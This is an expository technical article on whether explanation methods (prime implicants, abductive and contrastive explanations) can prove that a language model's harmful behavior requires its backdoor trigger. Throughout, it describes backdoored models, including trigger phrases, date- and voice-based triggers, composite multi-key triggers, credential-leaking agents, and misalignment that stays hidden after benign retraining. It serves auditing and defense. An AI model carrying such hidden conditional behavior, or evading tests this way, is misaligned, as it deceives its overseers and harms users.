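# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in Explanations of Model Behavior, and What They Can Certify About Triggers

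## What it means for a harmful behavior to need a trigger

People often explain a machine-learning model's output by naming conditions. A condition is sufficient if it is enough to produce the output, and necessary if the output would not occur without it. The difference matters in AI safety because developers and auditors would like to claim that a model does some harmful thing only when a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present in its input. For that claim to be true, the trigger must be necessary. Many explanation methods yield sufficient conditions, or facts about a single input, and it is easy to mistake these results for proof that the trigger is necessary.

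### Triggers and backdoors

The clearest cases are backdoors, which are behaviors that someone trains into a model so that they appear when a chosen trigger is present. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a worked example for beginners. A small language model is fine-tuned (trained a little further) on questions about capital cities, so that it gives the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. Some of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the answers to those questions agree with whatever the user suggested. After this training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehavior it switches on is the payload. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*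 (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to produce the payload when the trigger appears.

Researchers usually describe such a model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears, and for a working backdoor it is close to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for Khilar's models. The attack success rate measures whether the trigger is sufficient for the payload. It doesn't measure whether the payload can also appear without the trigger, and clean accuracy bears on that only for the untriggered prompts in the test set. A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance, because "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about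 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length.

In *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) call a trigger specific if the behavior activates for that trigger and for nothing else. Their triggers include the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, words related to Joe Biden, a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and a conversation about a particular famous person. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that operates software tools, which makes an extra call leaking credentials when its system date falls in 2026. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built speech models whose trigger is one person's natural voice. *Lethe* (2025), a work on removing backdoors, calls attacks activated by a topic or a style "triggerless", even though the topic or style serves as the trigger. To avoid this confusion, a trigger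 can be defined broadly as any property of the input that supposedly sets off the behavior, whether or not anyone planted it.

### A model as a function

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) treats a model as a function f from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. An input is a list of n yes-or-no features, and the output is one of two classes. For a safety claim, the features are properties of the prompt, such as whether it contains a certain phrase or asks for a certain kind of help, and the classes are "harmful" and "harmless".

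This picture needs some adjustment to fit a language model, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. One can either make decoding deterministic or count a prompt as harmful when the probability of a harmful answer exceeds a stated threshold. The picture also assumes that the list of features includes every property that affects the output. If it omits one, two prompts with the same feature values can get different outputs, in which case f is not a function of those features.

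One also has to say which inputs a claim covers. This set is the claim's input domain, D. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) defines a classifier over a stated set of inputs that may omit some combinations, for example because no applicant is both male and pregnant.

A is sufficient for B if B holds whenever A does. A is necessary for B if A holds whenever B does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. Either kind of claim can be local, concerning one input, or global, concerning every input in D. For example, a local claim might be that this prompt would have drawn a harmless answer if the phrase had been missing.

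The claim that a harmful behavior needs its trigger is global. Call it the necessity claim:

*For all x in D: if f(x) is harmful, then x contains the trigger.*

An "if … then" statement is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both:

*For all x in D: if x does not contain the trigger, then f(x) is harmless.*

Both versions exclude only inputs that lack the trigger and still produce a harmful output. The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright with the general rule that B is a necessary condition of A just when the absence of B is a sufficient condition of the absence of A. So if the trigger is necessary for harm, its absence is sufficient for an output that is harmless, at least with respect to this one behavior. A technique for finding sufficient conditions can therefore, in principle, establish that the trigger is necessary.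 To do so, it has to explain harmless outputs, but most people look for an explanation when they see a harmful one.

### A model with four features

A very small model is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has four features:

- t: the input contains the suspected trigger
- s: the input contains a second phrase, which nobody has thought to test
- q: the input makes a request of the relevant type
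- p: the input has some irrelevant property

Harm occurs when q AND (t OR s) is true. In Liu and Lorini's running example, which has the same form, a bank grants a loan if the applicant is employed and is either male or a property owner. Four inputs matter most.

| Input | t | s | q | p | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | harmful |
| x′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | harmful |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | harmless |
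| (unnamed) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | harmful |

Suppose an investigator finds x. Removing t turns x into y, which is harmless, so the investigator can truthfully report that the harm on this input depended on the trigger. But the necessity claim is false, because the input 0,1,1,0 is harmful and does not contain t. The investigator could not have learned this from x, but would have found that input by removing t from x′.

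Six of the sixteen possible inputs are harmful. All six contain q, but only four contain t. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* calls a feature value core to a class if every input in the class has it, and merely relevant if changing it takes at least one input out of the class. Its example is a college that admits only applicants who pass the entrance exam, and looks at grades only in some cases. Passing the exam is core to admission, and good grades are relevant to it. In the four-feature model, q is core to harm and t is only relevant. The necessity claim is that t is core to harm.

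The word "necessary" is also used in other senses. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that what people call a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit that burns down a house would not have done so without flammable material nearby, and lightning could also have burned the house down. The trigger t fits this description. Neither t nor q causes harm alone, but together they guarantee it, as would s and q. So t is "necessary" within its combination with q, even though harm can occur without t.

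Bassan and colleagues use "globally necessary" in another sense. For them, a feature is locally necessary at an input if changing that feature alone changes the output, and globally necessary if this is true at every input, including harmless ones. This property neither implies nor follows from the claim that every harmful input contains the feature. If harm occurred exactly when q and t were both present, every harmful input would contain t, but t would not be globally necessary in their sense, because changing t does nothing when q is absent. If harm occurred exactly when one of t and s was present without the other, changing t would always change the output, but an input with s alone would be harmful without t. A paper that calls a feature globally necessary may therefore not mean that harm requires it, so the paper's definition is worth checking before taking the phrase as reassurance.

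How likely a tester is to notice the two exceptions depends on how often the features occur. Suppose they occur independently of one another, with one set of frequencies in testing and another in deployment. The frequency of p makes no difference.

| | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| P(t) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| P(s) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| P(q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inputs that are harmful | 25.25% | 25.25% |
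| Harmful inputs that contain t | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance of harm when t is absent | 0.5% | 25% |

In testing, a harmful input without t requires q, s and the absence of t, which has probability 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0025. A team that draws 200 test inputs at random has about a 61% chance of never seeing such an input. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is still 8%. A quarter of the team's inputs will be harmful, and the trigger will be present in nearly all of those. In deployment, the overall rate of harm is exactly the same, but the trigger is almost never present.

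### What fixes the strength of the claim

The strength of the claim that a behavior needs its trigger depends partly on the domain of inputs it covers. If D contains only inputs without the second phrase, so that s = 0 throughout, the necessity claim is true of the four-feature model, because every harmful input in D contains t. Every harmful input in D also lacks s, so an analyst who took the pattern at face value might conclude that harm requires the absence of s, which is nearly the reverse of the truth. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove a related general result that explainers that compute sufficient reasons from only some of the possible inputs can return incorrect ones. Since "harm requires t" is the contrapositive of "the absence of t is sufficient for safety", their result also applies when someone draws either conclusion from a sample.

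Measurements on real models can vary just as widely with the choice of domain. Krčo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a language model that accepts audio, to transcribe anything the actor Judi Dench said as "I am hacked" and to transcribe everyone else normally. They then counted how often the model produced "I am hacked" for other speakers. Each such case is an exception to the claim that Dench's voice is necessary. The rate was 0.0% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recordings that the training had also drawn on. It was 0.2% on a second collection, VoxPopuli, and 19.5% on a third, FLEURS. Someone who had evaluated the model on only the first two collections would have had good reason to think that the behavior needed Dench's voice.

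The breadth of the trigger matters as much. It can be an exact string, a family of phrases or a meaning. A claim about an exact string is the strongest but also the easiest to refute, because real backdoors do respond to other triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that "Jim Bond" sometimes worked on models trained with the trigger "James Bond". Widening the trigger to a family that includes such variants can repair the claim. In the four-feature model, if the trigger is "t or s", the necessity claim is true over all sixteen inputs, but 50.5% of all inputs in deployment contain this wider trigger. If the trigger is widened further, to "any request of the relevant type", the claim remains true but is almost useless.

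When the trigger is a meaning, it is also hard to decide which inputs contain it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone bored on a road trip asked for ideas, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. To test the claim that this model misbehaves only in connection with fish or the sea, someone has to decide whether questions about sushi restaurants, submarines or Portugal count. If a program decides, its mistakes will either look like exceptions to the claim or hide real ones.

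The claim can either forbid exceptions or say only that they are rare. The strict version involves no probabilities, and a single harmful input without the trigger refutes it. Proving it means covering every input in D, which is computationally hard for large networks. The tolerant version needs a distribution over inputs, a percentage, and a choice of what it is a percentage of. Three choices are reasonable for the four-feature model. In testing, its harmful inputs without t make up 0.25% of all inputs, 0.5% of the inputs without t, and 1.0% of the harmful inputs. In deployment, the same three figures are 24.75%, 25% and 98%. Bassan and colleagues define a version that weighs all combinations of features equally. Their completion count fixes some features, lets the rest vary freely, and reports the share of combinations that keep the same output. With t fixed as absent, six of the eight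 combinations are harmless, so the count for a harmless output is 75%. This figure describes real traffic only if those eight combinations are equally common there.

A certificate is either a proof of the claim over a stated domain or a bound on exceptions with a stated error probability. The word is best reserved for cases where all three choices are explicit. A statement such as "We tested it and the behavior only showed up with the trigger" specifies none of them.

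### Three changes that can break it

A claim that was correct when it was checked can fail later, and different kinds of failure call for different precautions.

One possibility is that the same inputs arrive in new proportions. A strict claim over a fixed domain still holds, because if no input in D is harmful without the trigger, changing how often each input appears won't produce one. But a tolerant claim can fail. In the four-feature model, the share of harmful inputs that lack the trigger rises from 1% to 98% without any change to the model or to the set of possible inputs. The date trigger in *SilentCall* shows that the trigger's frequency can change just as much. Tests that use an earlier system date would never contain it, but an agent running in 2026 would encounter it in every conversation.

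Inputs can also arrive from outside the tested domain, where even a strict, fully proven claim doesn't apply. If the testers had excluded s from the domain, they could have proved that harm requires t. The first user to type the second phrase would then have found harm without t, but the proof would still be sound. People often use "distribution shift" for both new frequencies and new inputs, which is unfortunate because a strict claim still holds when only the frequencies change but doesn't cover new inputs.

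The developer may also change the model. A certificate covers one function f, and further training produces a new function to which the old proof does not apply, even on inputs that the proof covered. If the original model was harmful exactly when q AND t, the necessity claim held everywhere, but an update that adds sensitivity to s makes it false. An update can also make a behavior seem to need a trigger when it previously did not. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes such models misbehave on a wide range of unrelated questions, and then on as many as 10,000 examples of benign chat. The models could then pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. The behavior had needed no particular cue before the second round of training, but afterwards it looked as if it did, and the developers of such a model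 might well have believed it was gone. The mix of training data can also affect whether a planted trigger matters. *SilentCall* reports that when poisoned examples outnumber benign ones, the backdoor stops depending on its trigger.

### What people want the claim for

The most obvious use of a necessity claim is filtering. If the claim holds over D, a developer can reject every input that contains the trigger, and the remaining inputs will not produce the harmful behavior. If the developer instead cuts out the trigger and passes on the rest of the input, the claim covers the shortened input only if it is also in D.

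Suppose a model's harm depends only on q and s, and every input in D containing s also contains t, because both phrases come from the same template. The necessity claim is then true, since all harmful inputs contain t. Rejecting inputs with t prevents the harm, but removing t from them does not, because s is still there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar", which might be true because Solange makes seminars good or because she is good at picking them. Either way, we can infer from her presence that the seminar was good, but inviting her would improve it only in the first case. The necessity claim likewise lets us infer that a harmful input contains t, but not that t causes the harm. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) makes the related point that in logic, if x is necessary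 for y then y is sufficient for x, but if x is a necessary cause of y, it does not follow that y is a sufficient cause of x.

If t merely suffices for harm, given a request of the relevant type, a filter that deletes t can look effective in testing but do little in deployment. In the four-feature model, the filter cuts the rate of harm from 25.25% to 0.5% in testing, but only from 25.25% to 25% in deployment. Some triggers are also hard to filter even when the harm does need them. Krčo and colleagues point out that defenses can remove an added sound or word, whereas a filter against a person's voice would have to turn that person away.

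Developers also want to show that a harmful behavior needs its trigger because this helps them estimate how often the harm could occur. If the harm needs the trigger, it can't be more frequent than the trigger in real traffic, and an operator can count triggers in the logs without judging any outputs. If the trigger is only sufficient, its frequency is a lower limit on the frequency of harm. In deployment, t and q occur together in 0.5% of inputs, and an operator who took this as the total frequency of harm would underestimate it by a factor of fifty.

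A true necessity claim would also narrow the scope of testing. No team can try every input, but if the trigger is necessary, the team can limit its search for this behavior to inputs that contain it. Sufficiency doesn't justify that limit. A team that finds t, sees that it reliably produces the harm, and then tests only variations of prompts containing t will learn a lot about x and x′ but will never run 0,1,1,0.

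All three uses require necessity, and sufficiency adds nothing to them. Some attackers build backdoors whose triggers have parts that are each necessary but not sufficient. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a composite attack in which the attacker scatters several trigger keys over different parts of a prompt, and the payload appears only when all of them are present. If the design works as intended, a defender who knew just one key could block the behavior completely. But a defender who tested that key alone would probably dismiss it, because it does nothing by itself.

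## Abductive explanations and prime implicants

An abductive explanation of a model's output is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees that output, whatever values the other features take. When the computation succeeds, it proves that the guarantee holds for the model. A trigger is necessary for a harmful behavior exactly when its absence guarantees a harmless output, so this kind of proof could settle whether a trigger is necessary.

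### Prime implicants

The definition comes from the theory of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as t (the trigger is present) or ¬t (it is absent). A term is a set of literals joined by "and". A term τ is an implicant of a function f if f outputs 1 on every input that satisfies τ:

*For all x in {0,1}ⁿ: if x satisfies τ, then f(x) = 1.*

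An implicant is prime if dropping any of its literals would break this guarantee. In the four-feature model, where harm occurs when q AND (t OR s) is true, t ∧ q ∧ p is an implicant of harm but isn't prime, because p makes no difference. The prime implicants of harm are t ∧ q and s ∧ q, and those of harmlessness are ¬q and ¬t ∧ ¬s.

Every harmful input satisfies at least one prime implicant of harm, so t is necessary for harm across all 2ⁿ inputs if and only if t appears in every prime implicant of harm. If one of them lacks t, as s ∧ q does, an input can satisfy it without t and still be harmful. Equivalently, t is necessary if and only if ¬t by itself is an implicant of harmlessness.

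*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) also defines prime implicates, the minimal "or" statements that hold whenever a given output occurs. In the four-feature model, the prime implicates of harm are q and t ∨ s. If t were necessary for harm, t alone would be an implicate of harm.

### From Boolean functions to explanations

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, cite Quine (1952) for the basic notion of a prime implicant and McCluskey (1956) for functions that are undefined on some inputs. The use of prime implicants to explain classifiers dates from 2018, and Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces it to two teams working independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced "PI-explanations", short for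 prime implicant explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same object through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons". All these names refer to the same thing when features are yes-or-no and every combination of them is possible.

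Let v be the input whose output we want to explain, and D the input domain. A set S of features is an abductive explanation of f(v) if

*for all x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v),*

and no smaller set contained in S has this property. A set that meets the condition but may contain unnecessary features is a "weak" abductive explanation.

Unlike a prime implicant in general, an explanation can use only values that v has. Input x contains t and q but not s, so its only explanation is {t, q}. Input x′ contains all three and has two explanations, {t, q} and {s, q}. The harmless input y contains q but neither t nor s, and its only explanation is {t absent, s absent}.

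A minimal set contains nothing superfluous, but it need not be the smallest such set or the only one. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. One Republican's classification had 30 explanations, the shortest of which used nine votes.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues gave a simple algorithm for finding one abductive explanation. It works for any model that one can write down as constraints for a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. The algorithm starts with all of the input's feature values fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each feature, the solver looks for an input that agrees with the values still fixed but gets a different output. If there is no such input, the output is still guaranteed, and the algorithm drops the feature for good.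 If the solver finds one, the feature stays. In symbols, with C for the values still fixed, F for the encoded model and E for the output, the algorithm drops a literal l when

*(C \ {l}) ∧ F ∧ ¬E has no solution.*

An input with n features takes n solver calls. This is the complete run for y, in which t, s and p are absent and q is present:

| Feature to drop | Values still fixed | Harmful input found by the solver | Result |
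|---|---|---|---|
| t | s = 0, q = 1, p = 0 | 1,0,1,0 (this is x) | keep t absent |
| s | t = 0, q = 1, p = 0 | 0,1,1,0 | keep s absent |
| q | t = 0, s = 0, p = 0 | none | drop q |
| p | t = 0, s = 0 | none | drop p |

For x, the algorithm returns {t, q} regardless of the order in which it tests the features. For x′, the order matters. If the algorithm tries removing t first, the solver finds that s and q still guarantee harm, so the algorithm drops t and returns {s, q}. If it tries removing s first, it returns {t, q}, and an investigator who stops there won't learn that the second phrase has any effect.

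Ignatiev and colleagues saw the same effect in images of handwritten digits. Their program went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and it removed the top pixels while there were still plenty of others to guarantee the answer, so the explanations consisted mostly of the bottom part of the image. The explanations were logically correct but gave a reader little idea of why the network had recognized the digit.

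Input x′ also shows why the algorithm can't free several features at once after checking each one separately. Harm is still guaranteed if we free t alone or s alone, but not if we free both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that two features can each be irrelevant on their own but jointly critical.

### Why the harmless outputs matter

The explanation {t, q} for x proves that every input with the trigger and a request of the relevant type produces a harmful output. These are four of the sixteen possible inputs, and all four contain t, so the explanation proves nothing about inputs without t. If an explanation of a harmful output includes the trigger, it therefore shows only that the trigger is sufficient in some context.

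This is because the solver searches for harmless inputs when the output under explanation is harmful, and no harmless input can refute the claim that harm requires t. But when the output is harmless, the solver searches for harmful inputs, and any of these that lacks t refutes the claim. In the table, the second call returned 0,1,1,0, an input that a team testing only variations of x would never have run. Nobody had to suspect the second phrase beforehand, but someone had to include it in the list of features.

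An investigator can use this by starting from any harmless input without the trigger and trying to drop t last. If the necessity claim is true, the algorithm will drop everything else and return {t absent}, provided that harm is possible at all. If the claim is false, at least one of the earlier calls must fail while t is still fixed as absent, and the solver then returns a harmful input without the trigger. The order matters here too, because if the algorithm started from the input with no features present and tried t first, it would return {q absent}, which is correct but doesn't show whether the trigger is necessary.

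Checking the claim takes only one solver call, which fixes t as absent, leaves everything else free, and looks for a harmful output. The full explanation becomes useful when this call fails to prove the claim. The explanation {t absent, s absent} of y proves that every harmful input contains t or s, which is a weaker necessity claim with a wider trigger. Any explanation of a harmless output that lists only absent features can be read this way. If it lists two features, the wider trigger may still be useful for filtering, but if it lists hundreds, nearly every input may contain one of them.

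A single feature is sometimes enough to explain a decision. In Darwiche and Hirth's running example, a college has a compulsory entrance exam. For a rejected applicant who failed it, "failed the exam" is a complete explanation, and it proves that nobody gets in without passing.

Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for that decision. By this definition, t is necessary for the harmful output on x. If t alone changes, the output must change, but it may not if something else changes along with t. They give the example of a function that is true when Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. When all three are true, all three are necessary, but changing X and Y together doesn't change the output. Similarly, if we remove t from x and add s, the output is still harmful.

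An explanation of a harmful output refutes the claim that the trigger t is necessary if it leaves out t, as {s, q} does, and the domain includes inputs that have s and q without t. To prove the claim from such explanations, someone would have to collect all the explanations of every harmful input and check that t is in each one. Shih and colleagues compiled a complete list for their voting classifier, which has only 16 features, and found 506 explanations across all its decisions.

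### Phrases in a text

In the four-feature model, "the trigger is absent" is the value of one feature. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, and its natural features are the positions in the prompt, each holding one of many thousands of possible tokens. The absence of the trigger phrase is therefore a property of the whole sequence rather than the value of a single feature.

Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, so it could begin at 97 places in a 100-token prompt. Suppose the model misbehaves only when the phrase is present, and consider a prompt in which nothing else guarantees a harmless answer. An abductive explanation of that answer must fix enough tokens to rule out the phrase at all 97 places, which takes at least 25 tokens. The guarantee covers only prompts that have those fixed tokens in the same positions. It is therefore much weaker than the claim that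 the phrase is necessary for misbehavior, even though that claim is true of this model.

The trouble is partly that an ordinary explanation can mention only the exact values in the input. Darwiche describes a more flexible kind, called a general reason, which can use any condition on a feature's value that the input meets. In his medical example, a patient's diagnosis follows from having diabetes and blood type A, but also from having diabetes and any blood type other than AB or O. A general reason could likewise require that a token be anything except "ledger". If a prompt shares no tokens with the trigger, a general reason can use the condition that the trigger phrase appears nowhere in it.

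An auditor can also skip the explanation and put the whole question to a solver. The auditor can express the absence of the phrase as 97 short conditions, each requiring that at least one of four consecutive tokens differ from the corresponding token in the phrase. If other token sequences spell the same characters, the auditor has to exclude those too. These conditions are easy to write down, but the question is hard to answer because it covers almost the entire domain. Fewer than 2 in 10¹⁷ of all 100-token strings contain the phrase. If the trigger is something like a topic or a style, the auditor can't even write the conditions, because nobody has an exact list of the token sequences that count.

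### How large a model exact methods can handle

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) recall in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that checking whether a set of feature values guarantees an output is co-NP-complete in general. One counterexample refutes a guarantee, but no known method quickly confirms every true guarantee. The problem is easier for some simple models. For linear and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine independent pieces of evidence, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest explanation in little more time than it takes to read the input. Marques-Silva's survey lists decision trees as another easy case.

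Another approach is to convert the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that makes the same decision as the classifier on every input. Shih and colleagues did this for their voting classifier, and the diagram had 630 nodes. An auditor can then settle the necessity claim by fixing the trigger as absent and checking whether any path still leads to a harmful output, which takes time proportional to the diagram's size. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, points out that such diagrams can be used to prove global properties of a classifier as well as to explain single decisions. But the conversion is NP-hard, even for naive Bayes classifiers, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

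Neural networks are harder to explain. Those that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018 had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For networks that distinguished one handwritten digit from another, the average explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and included 64% of the image's 784 pixels. Their program didn't find a smallest explanation for any of these images within an hour.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested far bigger networks in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their image classifiers had up to seven layers, 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters. Computing a standard explanation took about 45 minutes per image for a three-layer network on handwritten digits, and about seven hours for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The seven-hour figure is an average over only three images.

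The explanations for the large networks were also not minimal. The verifier, which does the solver's job for neural networks, had 60 seconds for each question. Explanations for the seven-layer digit network contained 452 pixels on average. The verifier timed out on every one of these pixels without finding a counterexample, and the standard algorithm keeps a feature in that case. The guarantee is still sound, but a feature may now be in the explanation even if it doesn't matter. For y, a timeout could leave "p is absent" in the explanation. If the verifier times out on the crucial question for a necessity claim, the auditor has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

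De Palma and colleagues proposed recording the undecided features separately and continuing to vary them in later questions, which lets the verifier search more inputs for counterexamples. With this change, the average time to compute an explanation for the same network fell from four hours to 74 minutes. The average explanation contained 457 pixels, and the verifier had now found real counterexamples for 207 of them.

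Boumazouza and colleagues instead replaced exact answers with faster, conservative ones. Their method computes linear bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's true outputs. If the bounds rule out a change of class, the guarantee holds; otherwise the result is inconclusive. The bounds also limit the combined effect of many features, so the method can safely free a batch of them at once. On a network that recognizes traffic signs, it produced explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, against 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier tool. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on CIFAR-10. Other researchers have looked for network designs that are easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), for example, concerns networks that add up separate contributions from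 each feature.

The main obstacle to using these results for a necessity claim is that the domain is small. For the large networks, "whatever values the other features take" covers only slight changes to the other pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel vary by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 0.25 for digits but only 8/255 or 16/255 for photographs. Such an explanation for a clean picture of a stop sign could be correct and still leave open whether a bright sticker would change the answer, because a sticker changes pixels by much more than the method allows.

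*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) cites a study on language, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, in which "robust" again refers to limited changes around one input. But the large-scale experiments of 2025 and 2026 just described all use image classifiers with a handful of classes. A large language model has billions of parameters, and a necessity claim about it concerns nearly all possible prompts. For now, exact explanations are more realistic for a small classifier placed in front of a language model than for the language model itself.

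### New frequencies, new inputs and new models

Like any strict claim, an abductive explanation still holds when the frequencies of inputs change. In the four-feature model, both {t, q} for x and {t absent, s absent} for y remain correct when the second phrase becomes common. This is an advantage over any conclusion based on sampling, but {t, q} still doesn't show how much of the harm involves t. Probabilistic versions of these explanations are shorter because they tolerate a few exceptions, but they may no longer hold when the frequencies change.

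The guarantee doesn't hold outside the domain. If the list of features omits the second phrase because nobody thought of it, the solver can't vary it, and {t absent} may look like a complete explanation of y.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to an updated model either, although some explanations may remain true. If a model needed both q and t to respond, and an update makes it respond to s as well, {t, q} is still a correct explanation of x, but {t absent} is no longer a correct explanation of y. The only way to tell which explanations still hold is to check them against the new model. This takes only one solver call per explanation, whereas finding an explanation took one call per feature.

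Even retraining on the same data can change the explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the congressional votes, differing only in the randomness of training, and computed an explanation for why each network classified the same member as a Republican. The explanations ranged in length from three to five votes.

### Impossible inputs and domain constraints

A common objection to abductive explanations is that they are too long because they must hold even on inputs that could never occur. Gorji and Rubin give the example of two drugs, A and B, that doctors never prescribe together. If a classifier's decision depends on the patient taking A without B, the explanation will mention both facts, although the second follows from the first given the prescribing rule.

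Gorji and Rubin respond by building such rules into the definition. They treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so that an explanation only has to guarantee the output on the possible ones. If the formula κ describes the possible inputs and φ describes the classifier, it is enough to compute ordinary explanations of

*κ → φ*

which is true whenever an input is impossible or gets the output in question. They prove that the resulting explanations are never less general than those that ignore the constraint, and are sometimes shorter. The seemingly natural alternative κ ∧ φ, which treats impossible inputs as if they got the opposite output, has the reverse effect and produces the least economical explanations.

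Suppose the second phrase appears only in a template that also contains the trigger, so that s implies t. In the four-feature model, {t absent} is a complete explanation of y, because the absence of t guarantees the absence of s. The auditor therefore has a proof that the necessity claim is true over the constrained domain.

Cooper and Amgoud argue that constraints of this kind can create a new problem by making many explanations redundant. In one of their examples, the number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of features, even though one explanation covers every case the others cover. They therefore keep an explanation only if its coverage, the set of possible inputs it applies to, isn't strictly contained in that of another. When s implies t, every possible input that contains s and q also contains t and q, so their method would discard {s, q} as an explanation of x′ and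 keep {t, q}.

The same rule can help identify what a model responds to. In the earlier model, harm depends only on q and s, and the phrases s and t come from the same template. For an input that contains q but neither s nor t, {t absent} and {s absent} each guarantee a harmless output. The second covers more inputs, since it also applies when t appears without s, so Cooper and Amgoud's method keeps it and drops the first as superfluous. This helps a developer decide which phrase to delete from prompts. But the dropped explanation is the one that proves the necessity claim for t, so an auditor who reads only the remaining explanations could miss that the claim is true.

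Everything proved in this way depends on the constraint. Gorji and Rubin assume that excluded inputs are impossible and can be ignored. This is safe for some constraints, such as the rule that each position in a prompt holds exactly one token, which no user can break. But the rule that s appears only alongside t only reflects how someone wrote the template, and any user can break it by typing s without t. The original explanation of y, {t absent, s absent}, would have alerted the auditor to s. With the constraint in place, the explanation of y no longer mentions s, and Cooper and Amgoud's method also removes s from the explanation of x′. An auditor who uses constraints to shorten explanations therefore needs to report the constraints with the result and monitor real traffic for inputs that violate them.

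## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

An abductive explanation lists feature values that are enough to keep the output the same. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that one can change to get a different output while the rest stay fixed. A counterfactual explanation also gives the altered input. People tend to start with contrastive and counterfactual explanations because the obvious way to find out whether a phrase caused a harmful answer is to delete the phrase and run the model again. But that experiment compares only two inputs, so it can't show that the phrase is necessary for harm across all inputs.

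### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

Let v again be the input whose output we want to explain. A set C of features can change the output if

*there is an x in D such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside C, and f(x) ≠ f(v).*

C is a contrastive explanation if it has this property and no smaller set contained in C does. In the four-feature model, harm occurs when q AND (t OR s) is true, and three of its inputs have these explanations:

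| Input | Features present | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | t, q | harmful | {t, q} | {t} and {q} |
| x′ | t, s, q | harmful | {t, q} and {s, q} | {q} and {t, s} |
| y | q | harmless | {t, s} | {t} and {s} |

Removing either t or q from x makes the output harmless. Removing q from x′ is also enough, but if q stays, both t and s must be removed, because either one sustains the harm.

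The last two columns determine each other. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the abductive explanations of an output are the minimal sets that hit all its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

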